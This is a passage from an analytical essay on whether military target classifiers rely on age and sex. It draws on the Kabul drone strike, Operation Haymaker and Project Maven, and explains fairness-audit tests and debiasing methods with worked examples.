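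Holder thinks the more basic problem, which the inquiry overlooked, was that everyone was so focused on meeting the conditions for a lawful strike that nobody tried to find out whether the passengers were fighters. He doesn't accuse them of knowingly killing civilians, and he accepts that a single case can't show how common such reasoning is.

The image analysts could have been a much better safeguard than a check on a target's sex, because they were looking for signs that the crew was wrong as well as signs that it was right. They found some signs that it was wrong, but their warning reached the ground commander through the crew, who had already decided what the vehicles were.

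### A white Corolla in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other people, seven of them children. General Kenneth McKenzie said in a briefing broadcast by CNN (2021) that commanders had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks in the 36 hours before the strike. A recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. The military used as many as six drones to watch a compound it considered its best lead.

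Ahmadi drove a white Corolla, which The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) calls the most common vehicle on Afghan roads. Analysts followed him for about eight hours. He stopped at a place they associated with Islamic State and was involved in handing over a computer bag. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that the bag seemed significant because the airport bomber had used one. Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike* reports that he later loaded a package into the car, which the analysts judged to be explosives because of its size and how carefully he handled it. Common Dreams reports that Ahmadi was carrying water containers.

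Even several such signs together can be weak evidence when the description fits so many people. Suppose Kabul has 10,000 white Corollas, one of which belongs to the bombers. One innocent driver in 100 stops at a suspected address, one in ten hands over a computer bag and one in five carefully loads a heavy package, while the bomber is certain to do all three. If these actions are independent, about two innocent drivers will also do all three, so a driver who does them is twice as likely to be innocent as guilty. An aid worker carrying a laptop and water might do all three on an ordinary working day.

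Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, attributed the strike to confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of law. He said the military had never tracked the Corolla it was looking for. A later study of the video showed a child at the compound two minutes before the launch.

Said stressed how unusual the conditions were. The analysts were tracking several threats at once, had no sources on the ground and believed that another attack was imminent. He said a typical counter-terrorism strike would draw on days of information. Zenko, who also studied the earlier drone campaign, told The Intercept that people had been encouraged to take mental shortcuts because they expected a car bomb and had little time. More time would probably have helped, but only if analysts had used it to look for evidence that Ahmadi was innocent. The public findings describe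 a case based on his car and movements, and do not indicate that his age or sex made him a target.

The military at first said that large secondary explosions had shown there were explosives in the car, but journalists in Kabul established that this was false. Zenko estimated that the United States had carried out 350 to 400 strikes of this kind in Pakistan alone, with no documentary evidence available. If Ahmadi had lived in a remote valley that reporters could not reach, the records might still list him as a bomber.

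### What an army learns from the people it attacks

To retrain a target classifier, an engineer needs to know which of its earlier judgements were right. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes a common obstacle. A court can learn whether a defendant would commit a crime on bail only if the judge releases him, so the judge's decision determines which cases get a label. An army likewise learns little about the people it leaves alone, and it gets no reliable label even for those it kills.

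Engineers can use reviewers' approval as a substitute for the truth about who is a fighter. In the invented list of 1,000 people, the male-only check approved 995 and rejected five women. If engineers treated these decisions as labels, the retrained model would learn from 95 civilian men marked as fighters. It would learn from the five rejections only that women are not fighters, so it might rely on sex more than before.

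In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign and colleagues (2018) showed how such a loop can grow. They represented a police force's beliefs about two districts as an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each district. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of that colour, which makes a patrol there more likely the next day.

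If crime is equally common in both districts, the urn can settle at almost any mixture, depending largely on early luck. Suppose instead that a patrol discovers a crime on 10 per cent of days in one district and 8 per cent in the other. If police divided their patrols in proportion to crime, they would spend about 56 per cent of their time in the first district. But in the model, the first district's share slowly climbs towards 100 per cent, because police discover crimes only where they go.

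Crimes that residents report can weaken the loop without removing it. Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction in which the police count fewer of the discoveries from districts they visit often. With the right adjustment, the proportions in the urn approach the true ones.

The model assumes that a patrol discovers a crime only when there is one. An army that records dead men as enemies unless someone clears them can record an enemy after almost any strike on men. Its apparent success then depends on how thoroughly it investigates:

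recorded share of enemies = 1 − (share of civilians among the dead × share of those civilians whom investigators clear).

| True share of fighters among the dead | Recorded share if investigators clear 5% of civilians | Recorded share if they clear 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 40% | 97% | 70% |
| 10% | 95.5% | 55% |

When strikes are poorly investigated, a force that kills mostly civilians has records almost as good as those of a force that kills mostly fighters. A model trained on these records would learn that attacks on men nearly always succeed. If the force counts women and children as civilians by default, the model would also learn that attacks on them nearly always fail, regardless of what the men, women or children had done.

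### The unnamed dead of Operation Haymaker

Leaked documents show how the American military recorded the results of one such campaign, Operation Haymaker, a hunt for Al Qaeda and Taliban members in north-eastern Afghanistan. According to The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, the military counted a "jackpot" when a mission killed or captured the person it was looking for. It listed the people killed in airstrikes as EKIA, or enemies killed in action.

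| Five months of Haymaker | Missions | Jackpots | Killed | Captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground raids | 27 | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| Airstrikes | 27 | 19 | 155 | not given |

The documents give the airstrikes a success rate of 70 per cent, which is 19 jackpots (intended targets killed) divided by 27 missions. The rate would have been the same if the strikes had killed only those 19 people. The table lists 155 dead but doesn't show whether that number includes the jackpots. If it does, about 88 per cent of the dead were not the intended targets, and if it doesn't, about 89 per cent were not. Over 14 months, airstrikes killed 219 people and produced about 35 jackpots.

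The documents don't establish how many of the unnamed dead were civilians. Someone who was not the intended target could still have been a fighter, since a Taliban commander may well travel with his men. The intelligence source who leaked the documents said that the military labelled the dead as enemies unless evidence proved that they were not military-aged males or not unlawful combatants. He thought the others killed in Haymaker's strikes were more likely to be groups of men or teenage boys. His description closely resembles the counting rule that officials described to the New York Times in 2012, but it comes from one anonymous person, and the military declined to comment.

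The record of a strike on Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander, shows that the military could classify a dead man as an enemy before it knew who he was. A drone crew saw five military-aged males at a compound where Munib was known to sleep, matched one of them to a phone signal and fired. The slide recording the strike listed one enemy killed in action, though the military had not yet confirmed that he was Munib. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib in an operation the previous day, so either NATO misdescribed the drone strike or the drone had killed someone else.

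Better records were once possible in the same valleys. Between 2006 and 2010, when American troops lived at outposts there, a patrol could walk to the site of a strike, photograph it and talk to the families of the dead, according to Popular Science's *How the war in Afghanistan revealed an evolving drone fleet's mettle*. In the Haymaker raids, soldiers could also correct mistakes by questioning the people they captured and releasing anyone who was innocent.

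No public evidence shows that anyone has trained a target classifier on strike records from Haymaker or other American operations. It is also unclear from Abraham's account whether the Israeli army added the people it killed to Lavender's training data as confirmed operatives.

### Project Maven in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, is the best-known attempt to measure what happened to civilians after an AI targeting tool was introduced. It examined American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Project Maven in December 2017. Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses computer vision to find people and vehicles in drone video and other images. Its first models were trained on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Such footage can teach software what a vehicle looks like without showing whether anyone inside is a fighter.

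Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the Airwars counts for the two years on either side of that date.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

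Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rest reflects a higher average toll per strike. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from one in seven to one in five, but this could easily be due to chance because only about nine of the earlier strikes had such reports.

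American policy had also changed. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who then headed American special operations in Africa, said that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". Just Security's *Breaking the Silence on Civilian Casualties from U.S. Air Strikes in Somalia* reports that the new standards let officials attack anyone they were reasonably certain belonged to an armed group, without assessing whether that person was taking part in hostilities. Bot Mutiny adds that officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors.

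It is less clear how far commanders used their new freedom. General Thomas Waldhauser, who led US Africa Command, told journalists in April 2017 that he would keep the near-certainty rule, according to Informed Comment (2018). The policy change came roughly nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes strikes under both sets of rules. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven would better separate the two changes, but it would leave even fewer strikes to compare.

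Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. He found no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced civilian harm. That is a fair reply to them, but a reduction would be hard to detect from these figures because nobody knows how many civilians would have died without the software. Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, says its technology is critical to protecting civilians.

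None of this shows that Maven relied on age or sex. The counts don't indicate which people the software detected, what information it gave analysts about them or whether it made more mistakes about men. According to Shabibi, in one strike that did involve Maven, near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander decided to attack it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

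The clearest allegation that people followed targeting rules based on age and sex in Somalia comes from Bolduc. He told Amnesty International that almost all military-aged men in areas controlled by the armed group al-Shabaab had come to count as legitimate targets, according to the Mail & Guardian. Africa Command disputed this but refused to explain how it applied its targeting standards.

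## How to measure whether a classifier relies on age and sex

Researchers at SIPRI recommend that developers review and test military AI for bias. An auditor with access to a target classifier could run several tests. Some require only the scores and the age and sex of the people scored, while others also require data on who really was a fighter. No single test is enough, because a classifier can pass several and still base its scores mainly on whether people are young men.

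### Why overall accuracy misleads

Developers often summarise a classifier's performance by its AUC ("area under the curve"), as Sharma did for the medical models. For a targeting classifier, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fighter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen civilian, with a tie counting as half.

In the example town, 98 per cent of the fighters are men aged 16 to 45, and so are 24.3 per cent of the civilians. If a rule flags every man in that age band and nobody else, then for a random fighter and a random civilian:

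chance that it flags only the fighter = 0.98 × 0.757 = 0.742

chance of a tie = (0.98 × 0.243) + (0.02 × 0.757) = 0.253

AUC = 0.742 + (0.253 ÷ 2) = 0.87

The rule's high overall AUC comes from the 74 per cent of pairs in which the fighter is a man in the age band and the civilian is a woman, a child or an older man. Among men in the band, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

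The table compares this rule with two other models of the same town. One uses only the weapon-like sightings from the town's cameras, and the other combines those sightings with age and sex, all correctly weighted. Each model flags the people who get its highest score.

| Test | Age and sex only | Sightings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC in the whole town | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| AUC among men aged 16 to 45 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
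| Civilian men aged 16 to 45 flagged | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Other civilians flagged | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Scores match the true chances in both groups | Yes | No | Yes |
| Score of a man with a sighting, if his record is changed to say "woman" | Falls from 3.9% to 0.03% | Stays the same | Falls from 7.5% to 0.05% |
| AUC for guessing from the score who is a man aged 16 to 45 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

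A developer who chose between the two simpler models by overall AUC would pick the one that uses age and sex, although only the sightings help tell a fighter from a civilian man.

### Comparing accuracy and errors between groups

Within-group accuracy is the most direct check on whether a classifier has learned anything besides demographics. The auditor calculates the AUC separately for each group of people of the same sex and age band. Each group must include enough people whose true status is known, which is hard when almost all the fighters belong to one group. In the town, only 20 fighters fall outside that group.

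Wide age bands can also hide reliance on age. A model might do well among men aged 16 to 45 by ranking the 20-year-olds above the 44-year-olds. Narrower bands reduce this problem but leave fewer cases in each. With 98 male fighters, an auditor would have about three for each year of age. Sharma's study of medical images dealt with this by pairing sick and healthy patients of nearly the same age.

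A model can perform well within each group and still rely on age and sex. The combined model in the table has the same AUC among men as the model that uses only sightings, yet it gives a man with no sighting a much higher score than a woman with one.

The false positive rate for civilian men is the share of them whom the classifier wrongly flags. An auditor can best see who bears the mistakes by comparing this rate with the rate for other civilians. In the table, the combined model and the sightings-only model each flag 30 per cent of the civilian men. Adding age and sex cleared 22,494 women, children and older men, but none of the civilian men.

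A gap in false positive rates also doesn't prove that the classifier used the trait that separates the groups. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) tested a rule that predicted a new arrest for any Florida defendant aged 24 or under. The rule didn't use race, but its false positive rate was about 10 per cent higher for black defendants than for white ones. The black defendants were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33. Similarly, a classifier that used only sightings of weapon-like objects would flag more civilian men than women if men carried more hoes and lengths of pipe.

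Calibration by group compares scores with how often people in each group are actually fighters. Among men who score 5 per cent, about 5 in 100 should be fighters, and the same should hold for women with that score. This test can reveal that a model gives age and sex too much weight, for instance because the intelligence service has seldom looked for fighters among women or older men. In that case, women and older men would turn out to be fighters more often than their scores implied.

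But calibration cannot detect a model's reliance on a true group average. The rule based only on age and sex is perfectly calibrated if it gives every man in the band a score of 3.9 per cent and everyone else 0.03 per cent. The model that does not use age and sex fails the test, because it gives everyone with a weapon-like sighting a score of 2 per cent, when the true chance is 7.5 per cent for men in the band and 0.05 per cent for other people. An army that judged its classifiers by this test alone would have a reason to include age and sex in them.

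An auditor also generally cannot require both calibration and equal false positive rates. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) cites a proof that when one group has a higher base rate, equalising the false positive rates requires giving the same risk level to people whose actual risks differ, except in very unusual circumstances. The proof concerned crime, but the conflict is arithmetical, so it also applies to target classifiers, and it would be severe where nearly all the fighters are young men.

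### Changing a person's sex on paper

A counterfactual test measures how a person's score would change if they were a different age or sex but had done the same things. In the simplest version, the auditor changes "male" to "female" in a man's record and runs the classifier again. The auditor doesn't need to know whether he is a fighter. If his score falls from 7.5 to 0.05 per cent, the model depends on his recorded sex.

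If the score doesn't change when the auditor changes a man's recorded sex, the model may still be using a substitute for sex, such as the early calls to building sites in the example above. This is because the auditor changed only the recorded sex and left his calls the same.

A more thorough test would also change the other facts in his record that would have been different if he had been a woman. The auditor has to decide which facts those are. Calls to building sites may be a consequence of being a man in that town, but calls to a known rocket team are conduct and should stay in the record. These decisions depend on a theory of how sex affects people's lives there, which the classifier's data can't supply. The altered record may also describe a very rare kind of person, such as a woman with the work and travel of a male labourer, and the model's score for her may mean little because its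 training data included nobody like her.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) uses groups of real people instead of a single altered record. It compares how a system treated people similar to the complainant with how it treated people similar to the complainant's counterfactual version. It detected fewer cases when the researchers required a gap of at least 0.05 to count as discrimination, so an auditor should set the required gap before seeing the results.

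### Guessing a person's sex from the score

An auditor can also try to predict people's age and sex from their scores. In the town, the auditor can tell exactly who is a man aged 16 to 45 from the combined model's scores, because every man in that group scores higher than everyone outside it.

Scores will inevitably have some connection with sex if most fighters are men, but it should be small when fighters are rare. A flawless classifier that gave fighters 1 and civilians 0 would have an AUC of only 0.52 for identifying men in the age band, since 96 per cent of them would also score 0. If a real classifier's scores predicted people's sex much better than that, something other than fighting would be separating the men from the women.

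This test detects reliance on hidden substitutes for age and sex as well as on recorded columns, and it doesn't require knowing who is a fighter. But it can't show why scores are connected to age or sex. Civilian men may score higher because the model has inferred their sex, or because more of them do something that is real but weak evidence of fighting. The auditor could investigate by comparing men and women with similar conduct, although that again raises the question of which facts count as conduct.

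### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to a score. One common method is to shuffle a column so that its values no longer match the right people, then measure how much worse the predictions become. If shuffling the column for sex makes them much worse, the model was using it.

Attribution goes wrong when inputs overlap. For example, a table might contain both a person's sex and a phone subscription that only women have. A model that splits its weight between the two could still perform fairly well if either one were removed, so each would look less important than sex really was. If engineers deleted the sex column, attribution would give sex no importance and assign it to the subscription instead. An auditor reading a list of hundreds of phone features, each with a small contribution, might not notice that together they identified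 young men.

The results are even less certain if the model is secret and the auditor has to build an imitation. When Rudin and colleagues imitated COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants for their risk of committing further crimes, every version that included race could be matched by one that left it out and was nearly as accurate. Attribution would have given race some importance in one imitation and none in the other. They describe a separate analysis in which Fisher and colleagues examined all the imitations that fit the scores well and found which depend on race the most and the least. This gives a range, which probably reflects the uncertainty better than a single percentage.

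### What hit rates show

The simplest way for auditors to compare the decisions of a model they can't examine is the benchmark test, which measures how often the model selects people from each group. Patty and Penn give the example of Chicago's traffic cameras, which in 2020 ticketed households in mostly black postal areas at more than three times the rate of households in mostly white areas. The cameras probably weren't distinguishing drivers by race, and the gap arguably arose because speed limits and driving conditions vary across the city.

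Auditors usually try to adjust for such differences, but they can adjust too much. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which banks avoid lending in neighbourhoods where minorities live. A study that compares only applicants from the same neighbourhood would find no discrimination, because the banks discriminate by choosing neighbourhoods. Likewise, an auditor who compared only men and women with identical travel and phone habits could miss that a classifier was using those habits to infer sex.

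The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at the results of decisions instead. To apply this outcome test to police searches, an auditor compares hit rates, the share of searches that find contraband such as drugs or weapons. If searches of black drivers succeed less often than searches of white drivers, officers may be searching black drivers on weaker evidence. For a target classifier, the auditor would compare precision among flagged men with precision among flagged women.

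Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show how an outcome test can mislead. In their example, every white driver has either a 1 or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, and every black driver has either a 1 or a 50 per cent chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10 per cent. Their hit rate is 75 per cent for white drivers and 50 per cent for black drivers, which looks like discrimination even though the officers apply the same standard to everyone.

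The outcome test fails because it averages over everyone the officers searched, while a double standard would show up among the people they only just decided to search. This problem, called infra-marginality, arose in Raleigh, North Carolina, where police searched 4 per cent of the black drivers they stopped and 2 per cent of the white ones. They found contraband on 16 per cent of the black drivers they searched and 13 per cent of the white ones, so the outcome test suggested bias against white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how high the chance of finding contraband had to be before officers would search a driver. They concluded that the threshold was 6 per cent for black drivers and 9 per cent for white drivers. They acknowledge that it is hard to be sure which test is right, because the estimates depend on the model's assumptions.

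Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, proposed combining the benchmark and outcome tests. An auditor concludes that police hold a group to a lower standard of evidence only if they search its members more often and those searches find contraband less often. Gaebler and Goel proved that this conclusion is correct if one main condition holds. Among people with the same chance of guilt, the group's share must move in only one direction as that chance rises. They applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found evidence of discrimination against black people by 33 of 56 agencies, and against Hispanic people by 32. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), an audit of decisions about scientific papers, points out that an inconclusive result doesn't show an absence of discrimination.

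The condition fails badly in the example town. An army might use the sightings, the film of rocket launches, age and sex to list everyone with at least a 5 per cent chance of being a fighter. It would list about 7,833 men in the age band, of whom 8 per cent are fighters, and about three other people, of whom two are fighters. Because the army lists men far more often and is right about them far less often, the combined test would indicate a lower threshold for men, even though the threshold was 5 per cent for everyone. This happens because almost nobody outside the age band comes near the threshold, and the few who do have been filmed launching rockets.

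There is a more basic reason not to rely on hit rates here. Simoiu and colleagues say they test only whether officers apply different thresholds, not whether they use race to improve their estimate of a driver's guilt. A classifier that uses age and sex to compute its scores and then applies one threshold to everybody would pass even a perfect test of thresholds.

### How much of a COMPAS score is age

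Researchers have run audits of this kind on tools that score civilians for violence. One such tool, COMPAS, uses a questionnaire and criminal records, and its formula is secret. Stevenson and Slobogin analysed 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score for violent reoffending in 2013 or 2014. They measured how much of the variation in the scores they could explain using the defendants' age, sex, race, current charge and criminal record.

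| Facts used to explain the violence score | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Age | 57% |
| Criminal history and current charge | About 20% |
| Sex and race | 10% |
| Age and number of previous arrests | 68% |
| All of the above | 72% |

Age explained a further 48 per cent of the variation beyond what all the other factors explained, while no other factor added more than 5 per cent. Age alone explained 27 per cent of the variation in COMPAS's score for reoffending of any kind.

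Stevenson and Slobogin also report that 18-year-olds scored twice as high as 40-year-olds on average. That ratio means little because they had added five points to every score to make the numbers positive, and adding a different amount would have changed the ratio but not the shares of variation.

They could not tell how much of the effect came from age itself and how much from factors correlated with it. They had no data on work and education, which the questionnaire asks about, and young people are more likely to be unemployed. They argue that the distinction makes little practical difference, since young defendants get higher scores either way. That is true for the defendant, but someone trying to fix the tool would need to know whether to change the weight on age or the questions about jobs.

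Rudin and colleagues used a different method on data from the same county. They found the lowest COMPAS score at each age, assuming that the people with those scores had no other risk factors, so the resulting curve would show the effect of age alone. The curve fell steeply until about age 22 and then more and more gradually, although the company's documentation described a straight line. After they subtracted the curve from the scores, criminal history explained surprisingly little of what remained. They concluded that COMPAS depends heavily on age and seems to depend only weakly on criminal history, but they could not check this against the actual formula.

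Rudin and colleagues criticised Stevenson and Slobogin for using only linear models when the effect of age was curved. I think this objection is mistaken, because Stevenson and Slobogin gave each year of age its own term, which lets a linear model follow a curve of any shape. Rudin and colleagues also objected that missing questionnaire answers could distort the apparent effect of age. That objection is sound, and Stevenson and Slobogin had raised it themselves. Both methods show that age matters a great deal.

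### Age on Chicago's list

Chicago's police used a tool closer in purpose to a target classifier. The Strategic Subject List scored people from 0 to 500 for their chance of being involved in a shooting, as the gunman or the victim. According to the city's description of the data, *Strategic Subject List*, the algorithm used eight attributes, including a person's age at their latest arrest but not their race or sex.

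In 2017, after a newspaper's legal battle, Chicago published the scores of 398,684 people without their names. Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, found that age accounted for roughly 89 per cent of the variation in the scores, but gave little detail about how this was calculated. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) used a linear regression and found that the score fell by about 40 points for each additional decade of age. Nobody over 30 was in the highest-risk category, which began at 480. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) confirmed that younger people had higher scores.

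The list also reflected facts other than age. According to The New York Times, over a third of the people with the maximum score were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016, and having been the victim of a shooting or assault raised a person's score considerably. Even with a difference of 40 points between a 20-year-old and a 30-year-old, other facts can determine which young people get the highest scores. Age can explain most of the variation among 400,000 people but much less among the few hundred who attract the most attention. An auditor should therefore measure the influence of age near the threshold as well as over the whole list.

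Some police officers misunderstood what the scores meant. The Inspector General found that 16.3 per cent of the people on the list were confirmed gang members, but one district commander estimated that about 95 per cent were members or associates, and an intelligence officer said that everyone with a score was a gang member. Officers could therefore treat a young man's score as evidence of something he had never done. Stevenson and Slobogin warn that judges may make a similar mistake by taking the label "high risk" as a sign of bad character when it mostly reflects a defendant's youth.

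Outsiders can misread published data too. Posadas reported that more than a third of the people on the list had never been arrested, but the Inspector General later wrote that everyone who received a score had been arrested at least once in the previous four years. The public file may have recorded arrests incompletely. The police ended the programme in November 2019. Four of its six versions had not been evaluated by them or by the research organisation they had hired.

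These audits show that age can dominate a score for violence even when the tool also has a person's criminal record, and that outsiders can discover this if they get the scores and some of the inputs. They show much less about sex, because Chicago's list did not use it directly and none of the studies tested whether sex could be inferred from the other attributes.

They also can't show how much weight Lavender or any other target classifier gives to age. The people scored in Florida and Chicago had nearly all been arrested, so the tools had some record of their alleged conduct. A system that scores a whole population has no such record for most people, and it also has to compare young men with children and the elderly. I expect age and sex to explain more of its scores, but I infer this from how such models work, and nobody has measured it.

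### When nobody knows who was a fighter

Civilian auditors can compare scores with later events. Florida's courts record new arrests, and a shooting in Chicago usually leaves a police report whatever the scores of the people involved. These records are far from perfect. The Inspector General criticised Chicago's models for treating people as guilty of every crime they had been arrested for, even when a court had acquitted them, but an auditor can look up those acquittals.

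An army rarely establishes whether someone it flagged was a fighter. Within-group accuracy, false positive rates, calibration and hit rates all depend on knowing this, so labelling errors distort the audit. For example, an auditor might test the sightings-only model on 100 men labelled as fighters and 100 civilian men. The model's true AUC among men is 0.65. If half of the "fighters" are really ordinary civilians, the measured AUC falls to about 0.58. If analysts mislabelled those men because they appeared to be carrying weapons on camera, the measured AUC instead rises to 0.75, because the model makes the same mistake as the analysts.

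Demographic assumptions in the labels can reverse the result of a test. If an army counts dead men as combatants and dead women as civilians by default, its recorded hit rate will be close to 100 per cent for men and close to zero for women. An outcome test would then suggest that the army demanded stronger evidence before attacking a man than before attacking a woman. Gaebler and Goel's test requires unbiased outcomes, and they thought that California's police had probably recorded contraband accurately.

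Only the tests that compare scores with age and sex, or that change a person's record and rerun the model, avoid this problem. They can show that a classifier relies on age and sex without anyone knowing who is a fighter, but they can't show whether its scores are right.

An auditor who checks only people the classifier flagged can measure its precision but not its false positive rate, even with perfect labels. Israeli intelligence staff reportedly checked Lavender this way when they found it 90 per cent accurate. If 900 of 1,000 flagged men are fighters, the other 100 are civilians, which makes the false positive rate 10 per cent if 1,000 civilian men live in the area and 0.1 per cent if 100,000 do. The sample also doesn't show how many fighters the classifier missed, so the 900 might be nearly all the fighters there or a small fraction of them. Nor can it show whether the classifier did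 better than picking men of the same age at random, because nobody has checked how many of the men it left out were fighters. If everyone in the sample is male, the auditor also can't compare hit rates between men and women.

To fill these gaps, the auditor would have to investigate a random sample of people whom the classifier did not flag. In a population like the example town's, where 1 per cent of people are fighters, finding 100 fighters would take about 10,000 random investigations. If investigators checked only 300 unflagged people and found no fighters, up to about 1 per cent of unflagged people could still be fighters, the same share as in the whole town. Each investigation would also have to be thorough enough to recognise a fighter who was trying to look like a civilian, and an army that could do this reliably for 10,000 people would have much less need of a classifier.

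## What can reduce the reliance, and what the law requires

Several things can make a target classifier rely on age and sex, and most remedies address only one of them. For example, if men and women really do fight at different rates, a classifier can still rely on sex after false labels are corrected. Researchers have tested some of the remedies on photographs and online comments, where they mostly know the right answers, but nobody has published such a test on a target classifier.

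### Better labels and fairer comparisons

One of Abraham's sources said that analysts labelled civil defence workers as operatives for Lavender. If they did, a model that fits those labels more closely will flag more civil defence workers. Only people can correct this, by reviewing the cases, deciding who counts as a fighter and discarding labels that rest on a man's age or on where he died.

Methods designed to remove shortcuts can make false labels more harmful. Many of these methods give extra weight to examples that a simple model gets wrong, because such examples often contradict the shortcut. But mislabelled examples can contradict it too. Suppose a training set includes 20 women who are fighters and 50 civilian women whom analysts wrongly labelled as fighters. A model that has learned to associate fighting with men will classify all 70 as civilians, which contradicts their labels,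 so most of the extra weight will go to the analysts' mistakes.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that even a standard benchmark, the well-known set of bird pictures, contains wrong labels, which they left uncorrected. A score on that benchmark therefore measures agreement with the labels, including the wrong ones.

Choosing comparison civilians who match the known fighters in age and sex addresses a different cause, the make-up of the sample. Benchmark researchers call this group balancing. For the bird pictures, it means using as many pictures of waterbirds on land as on water, and the same for landbirds.

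Balancing the training sample to reduce one bias can also distort the scores. If half of the men in the sample are fighters, a model will give a man with a weapon-like sighting a 67 per cent chance of being one. In the example town, the true chance is 7.5 per cent. Unless someone corrects the scores for the real base rate, the model will greatly overestimate the chance that a man is a fighter.

### Training for the worst-off group

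Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a small group counts for little. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on the bird pictures, concentrates on whichever group has the highest error:

ordinary training: minimise the sum of (each group's share × its error)

Group DRO: minimise the largest group error

Suppose 95 per cent of the examples fit a shortcut and 5 per cent contradict it. A model that errs on 2 per cent of the examples that fit and 40 per cent of those that don't has an average error of 3.9 per cent. A second model that errs on 8 per cent and 10 per cent respectively has an average error of 8.1 per cent. Ordinary training favours the first model, and Group DRO favours the second.

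Fazla and Hashemi compared several methods on the bird pictures and on UrbanCars-B, a set of car pictures in which the background is the shortcut. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Group labels needed | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, classes balanced | None | 81.2% (98.0%) | 66.0% (83.3%) |
| Ordinary training, groups balanced | All data | 90.0% (98.2%) | 74.5% (87.2%) |
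| Group DRO | All data | 91.4% (93.5%) | 71.3% (85.6%) |
| Retraining the last layer | Held-out data | 92.1% (96.7%) | 77.5% (81.0%) |
| Fazla and Hashemi's selection of 10% of the data | None | 91.9% (92.8%) | 84.3% (86.9%) |

Some of the bird results come from other researchers' papers, so small differences between methods mean little. The gains over ordinary training are substantial, but they sometimes come with lower average accuracy, as with Fazla and Hashemi's method on the bird data. Group balancing improved accuracy on the worst group in that data without lowering the average.

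Most of these methods need group labels, which record both the right answer for an example and whether the shortcut is present. The labels for the birds give the species and the background. A target classifier would need labels for whether each person is a fighter and whether that person is a young man. A population register may supply age and sex, but the army is unsure who is a fighter, which is why it wanted a classifier. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues point out in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) that group labels are often missing, ambiguous or expensive even in ordinary applications.

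Fazla and Hashemi do without group labels by training one network to rely too heavily on whatever is easiest to learn, and a second to learn what the first missed. They then use both networks to select examples. This assumes that the easiest feature to learn is misleading, so if the best evidence of fighting were easy to learn, the method could treat it as misleading too.

Choosing less biased training data does not always help either. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested ways of selecting small training sets on ten benchmarks. Some selections weakened the link between the shortcut and the label, but the networks trained on them did not reliably do better on the group they classified least accurately.

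### Retraining the last layer

A network may have learned useful features that its final layer makes little use of, as Tsoy and Konstantinov found with hair colour. Engineers can then retrain only that layer on data they held back.

Hill and colleagues investigated why retraining the last layer works. They first suspected that it exploited a quirk in how networks represent their training data, but their experiments did not support this. They then varied the balance of groups in the original training data and in the held-out data used for retraining. Retraining helped when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data, and generally did not help when the balance was the same. The gain came mainly from the better balance, so an army that retrained the last layer on more records with the same balance as before should expect little improvement.

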